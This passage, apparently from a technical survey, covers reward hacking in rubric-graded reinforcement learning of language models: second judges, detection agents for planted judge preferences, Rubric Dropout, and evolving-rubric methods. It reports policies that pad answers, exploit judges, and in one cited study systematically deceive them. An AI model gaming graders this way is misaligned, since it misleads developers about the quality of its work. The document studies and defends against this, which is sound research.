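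Developers often also check the score on held-out prompts. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the held-out score rose along with the training score, which suggests the policy hadn't just memorized its training prompts. But the same judge graded both sets, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge would have scored well on both. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measurements from other judges or people.

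### A second judge with the same rubric

To look for judge errors, *Rubric Dropout* had two judges grade the same answers every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, gave the gold score. The proxy–gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects.

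If all criteria have equal weight, the two measures are linked:

$$\text{gap} = \text{overclaim} - \text{underclaim}$$

Underclaim is the share of criteria that only the stronger judge credits. At step 600 of the 8B medical run, the training judge credited 87.7% of criteria and the stronger judge credited 48.7%. The 39.0-point difference equals an overclaim of 41.5 minus an underclaim of 2.5. The stronger judge did not credit nearly half of the criteria that the training judge credited.

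Both measures are worth logging because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the gap but not in the overclaim fraction. The disputed criteria also show a developer where to look. The overclaim fraction covers all the credit an answer receives, whereas the exploitation rate covers only new credit.

The trend in the two judges' scores matters more than the size of the gap between them, since one judge may be stricter. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this, but judging errors that change as the policy changes could.

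The second judge should come from a different model family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge related to the training judge and an unrelated one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded medical answers on the same physician-written criteria. The share of criteria on which the related judge passed an answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. A developer who relied on the related judge would therefore have underestimated the damage.

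The cost depends mainly on the number of test prompts. With 64 prompts per training step and 16 rollouts per prompt, the training judge grades about 20,000 answers in 20 steps. If a second judge costs 20 times as much per answer, using it to grade 1,000 test answers in that time would roughly double the grading bill, while grading 300 would add about 30%.

Small test sets also make the curve noisier. In the medical run with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts, and their panel's score dipped from 0.379 to 0.369 between steps 250 and 300 but returned to 0.379 by step 350. A single drop is therefore weak evidence of a turning point. It is safer to wait for two or three low scores in a row and save every checkpoint in the meantime.

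### What the shared rubric hides

A stronger judge that uses the same rubric can't reveal a rubric gap. If a reply to the dizzy patient earns all 40 points from both judges but also recommends potassium supplements, which no criterion mentions, the proxy–gold gap and the overclaim fraction are both zero.

Developers can find such faults by scoring the answers on different criteria, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with the physicians' consensus criteria. The same judge applied both sets of criteria, so differences between judges can't explain why one score rose and the other fell. Much of the fall came in the first 50 steps, so a developer who first checks at step 100 could miss the start of the decline.

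Rubric-free comparison goes further because it doesn't depend on a second list for each prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second. With three judges, 500 prompts take 3,000 calls, so most teams would use fewer prompts or check less often. In the strong-judge medical run, each of the three judges separately preferred the starting model on 68% to 73% of prompts, so one judge's preferences are unlikely to have decided the result.

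But judges can share a weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring scored very well with the gold-standard judge. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy had earned these high scores by learning a systematic way to deceive the judges.

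Human readers need a plan because they can read only a small sample. If a fault occurs in 10% of answers, reading 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one case. If it occurs in 2%, the chance is 45%. Reading the highest-scoring answers improves the odds of finding faults that earn points.

When a reader notices a suspicious feature in the answers, Wang and colleagues suggest counting how often it occurs at widely spaced checkpoints, finding where it becomes more common, and reading more answers from that part of the run. To test how consistently readers judge a fault, five of the researchers independently rated how strongly 120 answers showed a known one, on a three-level scale. Pairs of raters gave the same rating 85% of the time. They had been told which fault to look for, so the result doesn't show that readers would discover it unaided.

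### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when the rubric is in its instructions. At each check:

1. The policy receives each of 300 prompts together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. The developer calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in view.
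3. The developer repeats the calculation for the same answers with only the prompt in view.
4. The gap is the second figure minus the first, averaged over all the answers.

In symbols, with $N = 300$ prompts and $K = 10$ answers per prompt,

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.80 with the rubric and −1.10 without it. The gap is −0.30, so removing the rubric multiplies a typical token's probability by $e^{-0.30}$, or about 0.74. As the gap rises toward zero, the policy becomes more likely to write the same response without seeing the rubric as it would after seeing it.

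Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both measures rise during training, so when they peak is better evidence than the correlation. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with a weak judge, the gap peaked at the same step as the panel score for the 7B and 14B policies, and 75 steps earlier for the 32B policy. The checkpoint with the highest gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on the panel's 100-point scale, while the checkpoint chosen by the training judge's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below. Both differences are small, and a developer can recognize a peak only after the run has passed it.

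A gap can also close for the wrong reason, if the answers written with the rubric get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the two weak-judge runs. With the rubric, the medical policy scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, far above its best score of 0.38 without it. They also ruled out length as the main explanation, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

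The gap doesn't reliably detect omissions in the rubric, because its reference is the policy's own attempt to satisfy that rubric. If padding meets more criteria, the policy may pad its answers when it sees the rubric, and learning to pad without the rubric then counts as progress. The instructions tell the policy to remain truthful and safe, which might keep some unlisted faults out of the reference answers. That wasn't enough in the strong-judge medical run, where the gap kept closing until the end even though the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model.

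### Testing detectors on planted weaknesses

It is hard to test a detector on an ordinary run because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues' environment with planted judge preferences, the onset can be estimated. It is the first step at which the planted bonus has raised the average reward by a set amount and the rewarded feature appears in a set share of the top-scoring answers. Since the bonus is 0.5, an average increase of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earn it. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset.

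They then built a language-model agent to find the onset from the training logs. The agent has access to prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses which feature has changed, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread. They compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

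| Detector | Average error in steps | Runs missed, out of six | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 45 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 46 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 70 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Simple monitor | 72 in the runs it caught | 3 | Under $0.01 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 100 in the runs it caught | 3 | Under $0.01 |

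The simple monitor probably missed half the runs because it judged each step separately. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal until a reader notices that nearly all answers now end that way.

The ranking of the agents is less certain. When both agents used the same model, the specialized agent's advantage over Claude Code came entirely from one run, in which Claude Code was 104 steps late. Over the other five runs, Claude Code's total error was slightly smaller, at 94 steps compared with the specialized agent's 104.

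The comparison includes only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. The agents also worked from the logs of finished runs, and each run had a single planted preference that left visible traces. Their success shows that an agent can cheaply reconstruct when an obvious fault began to spread, but not that it would catch a subtle one in time to stop the run.

### Slowing exploitation with Rubric Dropout

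*Rubric Dropout* tries to slow exploitation by rewarding a different random selection of criteria at each step:

1. For each prompt, the program randomly drops a set fraction of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but keeps at least three.
2. The judge grades every rollout on the full rubric in the usual way.
3. The program calculates the reward from the remaining criteria and divides by their total weight.
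4. All the rollouts for one prompt share the same selection, so their scores remain comparable.
5. GRPO updates the policy, and the program draws a new selection at the next step. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

The method needs no extra judge calls. Its rationale comes from a technique of the same name that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. Suppose each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, and let $a_k$ be the points that criterion $k$ adds to a rollout's lead over its group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the lead has

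$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k a_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

Suppose two rollouts each lead by 6 points under the full rubric, one entirely from a single criterion and the other from 1 point on each of six criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 3, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion.

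The researchers treat this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. The intuition also holds less well when a generic criterion such as "well-organized" appears in every rubric. Each prompt gets its own selection, so about half of the prompts still reward that criterion at each step. A template that satisfies it keeps earning points, and much of the noise averages out across prompts.

The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments. The next table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 on prompts and criteria that the policies hadn't trained on.

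| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the 8B policy, 50% dropout also lowered the overclaim fraction from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The policies' scores on the training rubrics barely changed. In a wider medical test, dropping 20% to 50% of criteria helped, while dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

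Most of these results come from single runs, and scores can vary between runs. The 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2, the largest gain in medicine, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, almost the same as without dropout. The gains in science are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three sizes.

A variant called Block Dropout groups near-duplicate criteria and drops them together. If three criteria express the same demand and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the demand 50% of the time. In the reported comparisons, Block Dropout raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, with the largest gain again for the 4B medical policy. In the earlier pair of runs, however, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 versus 25.1 for Block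 Dropout.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 8B science policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping early would have helped more, since the run without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. A developer who can afford a stronger judge should rely first on saving the best checkpoint and use dropout as a supplement.

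Dropout also can't reward a quality or penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the broader point that methods that act during training don't repair defects in the rubric itself.

Another common way to slow exploitation is to penalize drift from the starting model more strongly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong enough penalty kept the medical policy's consensus score from falling, but only because the policy hardly learned anything. Its answers stayed close to the untrained model's in length, detailed score and consensus score.

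### Reading the signals in one run

Imagine a run that trains a medical assistant on rubrics like the one for the dizzy patient. Before it starts, the developer sets two rules:

- If the stronger judge's score is below its best at two checks in a row, stop and return to the best checkpoint.
- If rubric-free judges prefer the starting model on more than half of 200 test prompts, have a clinician read 30 answers. If it happens again at the next check, stop.

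These invented figures show what the developer might see:

| Step | Training judge | Stronger judge, same rubric | Overclaim | Self-internalization gap | Trained answer preferred without rubric | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 38% | 9% | −0.40 | – | 220 |
| 50 | 52% | 44% | 10% | −0.35 | 57% | 240 |
| 100 | 58% | 49% | 11% | −0.31 | 61% | 260 |
| 200 | 68% | 57% | 13% | −0.25 | 58% | 340 |
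| 300 | 75% | 63% | 14% | −0.21 | 44% | 480 |
| 400 | 80% | 67% | 15% | −0.18 | 33% | 650 |

The training score and the stronger judge's score both rise throughout, and the self-internalization gap keeps closing. Only the rubric-free preference changes direction, between steps 200 and 300, while the answers get longer.

With 200 prompts, a result of 44% or lower would occur by chance about one time in 20 if the two models were equally good. The developer therefore continues the run past step 300 but asks a clinician to read 30 of the highest-scoring answers. The clinician finds that 12 of them bury the advice on urgent care under tips the patient didn't ask for. At step 400 the preference falls to 33%, which is far too low to attribute to chance, and the developer stops the run.

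The evidence suggests a gap in the rubric. Using a better judge would help little, because the stronger judge also gives the later answers higher scores. The developer should return to step 200 and repair the rubric before training further. Step 100 has a slightly higher preference rate, but the difference is within sampling error, and the stronger judge scores the step-200 policy eight points higher.

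If the stronger judge's score had instead fallen from 57% at step 200 to 54% and then 51% while the training judge's score kept rising, that would suggest judge error. The developer could keep the step-200 checkpoint and resume from it with a more accurate judge, perhaps with the same rubric. If rubric-free judges clearly preferred the starting model from the first check at step 50, there might be no trained checkpoint worth keeping, and the developer would need to revise the rubric before another run.

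## Adding and replacing criteria while the policy trains

A developer who finds a rubric gap at step 300 can stop the run, fix the rubric and resume from an earlier checkpoint. But people need weeks or months to revise thousands of rubrics, and the revised rubrics then stay the same until someone notices the next fault. Since late 2025, several research groups have instead had a language model revise the criteria during the run, using the policy's latest rollouts as evidence. These are called evolving rubrics.

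### Turning differences between answers into criteria

Rezaei and colleagues call their method OnlineRubrics. It starts from a rubric that people wrote for each prompt and adds temporary criteria whenever the prompt comes up in training:

1. The current policy answers the prompt several times. So does a control policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
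2. A language model, o3-mini, reads one answer from each policy along with the existing rubric. It looks for differences that the rubric misses and turns them into new criteria with positive whole-number weights.
3. The program repeats this for eight pairs of answers.
4. A model merges duplicates among the new criteria, which leaves about eight.
5. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every rollout on the human-written criteria and the new ones together.
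6. GRPO updates the policy. When the prompt comes up again, the program starts afresh from the human-written rubric.

The method's theoretical motivation is the bound on how far missing criteria can push an update off course. It compares two answers because Rezaei and colleagues found that models identify new criteria more easily from a pair than from a single answer. They instruct o3-mini to watch for reward hacking, including switches of language that might confuse the judge, and to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers.

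One version of the method added 13 criteria for the question about making a ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal. One rewards well-justified yields, temperatures and reaction times, which partly closes a gap in the human rubric, where any discussion of yields earned points. Others are less useful. The user wanted an economical plan and a list of hazards, but the new criteria also reward advice on purification and large-scale production. One criterion gives 3 points for being concise, while most of the others reward more content. Two largely repeat human-written criteria on starting from glyoxal and naming chemicals correctly. Together the 13 are worth 43 points, compared with 51 for the merits in the human rubric, so 46% of the maximum score now depends on criteria that a model wrote during training.

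Rezaei and colleagues compared OnlineRubrics with fixed human-written rubrics and with two simpler ways of extending them. One adds the same criteria to every prompt's rubric, and the other has o3-mini derive new criteria from a single answer by the starting model.

| Measure | Fixed human rubric | Plus universal criteria | Plus criteria from one answer | OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control |
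|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general prompts | 61.0 | 59.4 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| Win rate, general prompts | 62.2 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.4 | 53.8 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Rubric score, expert prompts | 39.2 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
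| Win rate, expert prompts | 51.8 | 53.3 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 36.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 79.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the fixed rubric on all nine measures. The best-known result is the rise from 46.4 to 55.0 on AlpacaEval. The paper's text attributes this rise to the version that uses the starting model as the control, but its table lists 54.0 for that version and 55.0 for the version that uses the previous policy.

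Much of that rise may come from longer answers. After adjusting for length, the previous-policy version leads the fixed rubric by only 2.4 points, and universal criteria do as well. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to fewer than four of the 198 questions.

Each of the simpler additions beat the fixed rubric on six measures and did worse on three. Adding universal criteria lowered both scores on general prompts, perhaps because criteria that suit every prompt can't describe what matters in a particular one. Adding criteria drawn from a single answer helped on the project's own prompts but lowered accuracy on both tests with fixed answers.

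Two other groups have rerun OnlineRubrics while testing their own methods. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, it scored 0.1 to 1.4 points above fixed rubrics on average across seven benchmarks, depending on the model. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that it scored below fixed rubrics on the hard subset of HealthBench. Their 8-billion-parameter policy earned 37.7% of the available points with OnlineRubrics and 38.3% with fixed rubrics, while their 4-billion-parameter policy earned 8.0% with OnlineRubrics and 27.8% with fixed rubrics. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, and Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. Still, the reruns suggest that the benefit over a fixed rubric is usually small and depends on the setup.

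### When the difference is a mistake

OnlineRubrics can also reward an error, as Rezaei and colleagues' own limewater example shows. One of the two answers calls the reaction "specific to CO2", which they count as a merit, although sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. (It forms calcium sulphite, a white solid that barely dissolves in water.)

Under the fixed rubric, the two answers tied at 9 out of 9, so the false claim had no effect on the update. If o3-mini turns the supposed merit into a criterion worth 3 points, the answer with the false claim scores 12 out of 12 and the other scores 9 out of 12. GRPO then makes the mistake more common.

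The instruction to base every criterion on one of the answers keeps o3-mini from making up requirements, but it doesn't make o3-mini check whether the answers are true. A model that could also consult sources would be more likely to catch the error.

### DR Tulu and its buffer

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) give the rubric writer such sources in *DR Tulu*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. Its rubrics have two parts.

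The first part consists of persistent criteria. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes criteria from the documents it finds. These stay in the rubric throughout the run. (For about 4,000 of the 9,000 or so prompts, the team used rubrics from an existing dataset instead.)

The second part changes. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a prompt, including the material the agent found, and compares them with the current criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't cover, and negative criteria for bad habits.

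One such habit is copying sources word for word. The agent earns a separate reward for citations that support its claims, and copying is the easiest way to make a claim match its source. A negative criterion lowers the score of a report that copies.

New criteria at every step would soon make the rubric too long, so a buffer limits their number. The judge gives each rollout 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The program deletes any changing criterion on which all the rollouts score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps those at the top. In this invented example, four rollouts report on dizziness caused by blood-pressure drugs, and the buffer has room for three criteria:

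| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies passages word for word (negative) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Cites a trial in older patients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Names other drugs that add to the effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | Kept |
| Explains the cause in plain words | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 | Dropped, buffer full |
| Suggests standing up slowly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Dropped, no spread |
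| Says how common the problem is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dropped, no spread |

The ranking favours criteria that give GRPO a strong signal now, whether or not they are important. The program drops the last criterion in the table, which no report meets, just as it drops the one that every report meets. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share $p$ of rollouts meets, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest when half of them meet it. A criterion for a dangerous error that appears in one of eight rollouts therefore has a standard deviation of 0.33 and ranks below a criterion for a trivial feature that appears in four of the eight, which has a standard deviation of 0.50.

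The finished agent averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks of long research answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Most of that gain did not come from the changing criteria. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial search-based criteria, the average on three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower. But the gap widened during training, as expected if a fixed list gradually falls behind the policy.

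They also compared three kinds of fixed rubric over 500 steps, starting from a model that averaged 54.7. After training, the average was 54.8 with a general rubric for all prompts, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote without searching, and 56.7 with search-based criteria. In this test, searching before training added 1.1 points, and changing the criteria later added up to 2.

In another test, Qwen3-8B, the model the agent was trained from, replaced the GPT models as both judge and rubric writer. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did both jobs. The method therefore doesn't need a much stronger model to write the criteria.

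Others have tried the buffer without the search, and it did slightly worse than fixed rubrics on video scripts, other writing and roleplay. Since searching is central to DR Tulu, these results don't contradict the original ones, but they suggest that adding criteria with a high spread isn't enough.

### Replacing only the saturated criteria

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose one of those tests in *RARE*. They point out that a buffer can discard a criterion that still separates good answers from bad ones, just because other criteria have a higher spread. RARE replaces a criterion only when all eight rollouts get full credit on it. It keeps criteria that all eight fail, since those may describe something the policy has yet to learn.

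For each prompt, GPT-5.4 replaces up to three saturated criteria at a time. For each one, it looks for a remaining difference between the rollouts and writes a new criterion about that difference, with the same maximum score as the old one. The judge then scores the same rollouts on the new criteria before GRPO updates the policy.

In one example, all eight video scripts included every element the user requested, so a criterion about coverage was saturated. GPT-5.4 replaced it with one about whether the ending explains the earlier events. One script kept full credit because its final reveal accounted for the clues. Another got none because it explained its ghost as a fear of failure but didn't account for the supernatural events.

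Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three types of video script, with four random seeds. The average test score was 71.98 with a fixed rubric for each prompt, 73.96 with replacement criteria that described desirable qualities, 75.80 with replacements that described flaws to avoid, and 74.63 with a mixture of the two. An adaptation of DR Tulu's buffer scored 70.37. Rollouts show which mistakes the policy actually makes, so the larger gain from criteria about flaws fits the argument that rubric authors find merits easier to list than mistakes.

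GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and also graded the test, so its preferences may have inflated the gain. Two further checks reduce that concern. Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from the flaw-focused version for all three types of video. In a small human test, five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three ratings per pair. The majority of ratings favored the flaw-focused version in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13, and the other nine were ties or unresolved.

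*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness* makes saturated criteria stricter and relaxes those that no rollout meets even when the policy can see the rubric. Its 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 61.9 across the seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for a fixed rubric. But the method also trains the policy to imitate its own behavior when it can see the rubric, so the changed criteria may account for only part of the gain.

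### Training the rubric writer

In these methods, the rubric writer never improves. Ding and colleagues instead train the rubric writer alongside the policy. The two share one base model, with a small set of extra weights for each role. At every step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the rubric writer produces several complete rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over the rubrics.

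The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts:

- how far the rubric spreads the answers' scores
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely it resembles the rubric that physicians wrote for the same prompt
- how much the policy's answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them with the new rubric in view

The first part is 0.27 for a rubric that scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and zero for a rubric that scores all four 0.8.

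On the hard subset of HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter policy earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for a policy trained on the physicians' fixed rubrics. The 8-billion-parameter policies earned 42.3% and 38.3%, respectively. Physicians also wrote the test criteria, but the same model judged both training and test answers.

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to alternate between the roles of policy and rubric writer. While the model trains as the policy, a program sorts the groups of rollouts. Groups with a clear spread of scores update the policy. If the scores are nearly equal because the answers are nearly the same, the program skips the group. If the answers differ but the scores don't, it treats the rubric as the cause and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once too many groups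 have uniformly high scores, the model switches to training as the rubric writer on the stored pairs, and it switches back when that training stops producing gains.

The resulting policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and code with answers that a program can check. A method that switched roles every 50 steps averaged 71.3, and fixed rubrics from the same base model averaged 70.1. These tests don't depend on the training judge, so the scores are good evidence that the policy really improved.

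The way the rubric writer learns has a weakness, however. Its reward depends on keeping the stored answers in their old order and widening the gap between them. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap under the old rubric and $m$ the gap under the new one, the reward is

$$\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Suppose the old rubric gave one answer 0.82 and another 0.80, but the second is better. A new rubric that scores the first answer 0.30 higher receives the maximum reward of 1, while one that correctly scores the second 0.30 higher receives −1. The program stores only the pairs that the old rubric scored almost equally, so their order is often unreliable. When the scores tie exactly, an arbitrary rule decides which answer counts as better.

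The rubrics were still useful despite these errors. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick the best of several answers, they led to an average score of 49.2, compared with 46.0 for the method with fixed turns. But this result can't show how much better the rubric writer might have been with correctly ordered pairs.

### Changing how the points add up

New criteria may have little effect if the scoring gives them too little weight. Suppose an answer scores 9 out of 10 on each of four criteria but relies on invented statistics. If it scores 2 out of 10 on a new fifth criterion about evidence, its average falls only to 7.6. A rule that deducts 4 points for invented statistics would instead lower its score from 9 to 5.

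*EvoRS* therefore lets a language-model agent change the scoring as well as the criteria. Every five training steps, the agent looks at recent rollouts and their scores, diagnoses a fault and proposes several repairs. It might reword a criterion, replace a graded score with a checklist or a deduction, or change how the parts combine. The program tests the current and proposed versions on the same rollouts and adopts a proposal only if it fixes the fault without damaging the other scores.

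The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged the verdicts of three judges:

| Reward during training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric from which *EvoRS* starts | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final version of the reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Criteria, scoring and combination all change | 57.0 | 65.7 |

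The full method improved on the starting model by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay. In roleplay, changing only the criteria achieved about a fifth of the full method's advantage over the fixed rubric. A rubric author who edits only the wording may therefore miss the larger problem, at least in this kind of task.

The fourth row tests whether a developer could run the process once and reuse the finished rubric. This worked less well than letting the reward change during training. A plausible reason is that the finished rubric corrects the faults of a trained policy, while a new policy starts with different ones.

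The methods differ most in what they change and in who makes the change:

| Method | What changes | Who writes the changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RARE* (Tian and colleagues) | Saturated criteria | GPT-5.4 | 75.8 on video scripts, against 72.0 with fixed rubrics |
| *EvoRubrics* (Ding and colleagues) | The whole rubric, at every step | A rubric writer that trains with the policy | 36.6% on hard HealthBench prompts, against 27.8% with fixed rubrics |
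| *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution* (Chen and colleagues) | The rubric writer, when scores saturate | The policy itself, in a second role | 73.0 on eight benchmarks, against 71.3 with fixed turns |
| *EvoRS* | Criteria, scoring and combination | A language-model agent | 65.7 in roleplay, against 59.9 with its starting rubric |

The four results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All of them also come from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each paper reports on its own method.

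### What the changes cost

A language model revises criteria far faster than people do, but it takes many extra calls. In OnlineRubrics, each visit to a prompt requires eight calls to compare answers and one to merge the resulting criteria. Three passes through 1,500 general prompts therefore require 40,500 extra calls, on top of the 72,000 answers the judge must grade. Generating the control policy's answers also takes computing time.

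Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of HarnessRL, a more elaborate system that changes the criteria, gives the policy temporary hints, and selects certain prompts to train on more often. On a cluster of 128 Nvidia H100 processors, 100 steps took 6.7 hours, about 1.6 times the 4.3 hours that ordinary GRPO took. Half of the extra time went into testing proposed changes before adopting them.

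HarnessRL made up for its preparation time by learning faster. On tests outside its training data, it reached its best checkpoint after 17.5 hours, including preparation, while GRPO with a fixed rubric took 20.4 hours to reach a lower score. A developer saves time only by stopping near the best checkpoint, and so needs a reliable way to recognize it.

### A score that no longer measures progress

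With an evolving rubric, the training score can't reliably track whether the policy is improving. Suppose eight answers to the dizzy patient average 32 points out of 40, and all of them meet a criterion worth 8 points. A program replaces that criterion with a harder one, also worth 8 points, that only half of the answers meet. The average drops to 28 points, or from 80% to 70%, although the answers haven't changed. A later rise to 75% would be weak evidence about whether the policy is better than it was at 80%.

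GRPO still works when the criteria change during training, because it compares only rollouts that the judge scored on the same criteria. But the developer needs a separate test with fixed criteria. OnlineRubrics and RARE both use one.

Later changes can also undo earlier ones. In HarnessRL, a model must show that a proposed change has the intended effect on the current policy's answers, and it can look up earlier changes to the same rubric. By the end of training, 1.6% of the adopted changes to criteria undid a recent one, compared with 22.3% without the test and the record of earlier changes.

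Those safeguards also accounted for most of the benefit. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.9 on outside tests with a fixed rubric and 49.8 with HarnessRL, but only 44.1 with HarnessRL without the safeguards. HarnessRL changes more than the criteria, so not all of its gain can be attributed to them. A version that changed only the criteria and kept the safeguards scored 47.2.

Even the full system put many answers in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues compared its scores with the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 5, which judged pairs of answers without the rubric. At the end of training, the two agreed on 48.9% of pairs, compared with 38.4% for a fixed rubric. In another 27.2% of pairs, the full system's scores ranked one answer above the other, but the ranking didn't match Claude's verdict. In the rest, the scores tied.

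### Faults that return after a criterion has gone

Dropping a saturated criterion doesn't affect the current update, but it creates a risk for future ones. If a later rollout fails that criterion, the rubric will no longer lower its score.

Suppose every answer to the dizzy patient says to seek urgent care after fainting, which earns 8 points under a criterion the author wrote. A program replaces that criterion with one that gives 8 points for a short answer. The policy then learns to shorten its answers by leaving out the advice on fainting. The omission loses no points, because no criterion rewards that advice any more, and the shorter answer may gain 8.

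Tian and colleagues looked for this problem and found that later scripts still largely met the criteria that RARE had replaced. But their runs lasted only two passes through the data, and habits may take longer to fade. Of 846 replacements that had lowered scores at first, 207 (24.5%) were saturated again when the same prompt returned in the second pass. Longer runs would therefore need repeated replacements, each of which removes another check.

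In one HarnessRL example, a science question about filter paper, the system removed criteria about the coupling chemistry and had to restore them at step 260. It could do so because it keeps a record of earlier criteria. It also protects some of the original criteria, called anchors. Their wording can't change, and together they keep a fixed share of the total weight. DR Tulu's persistent criteria offer similar protection.

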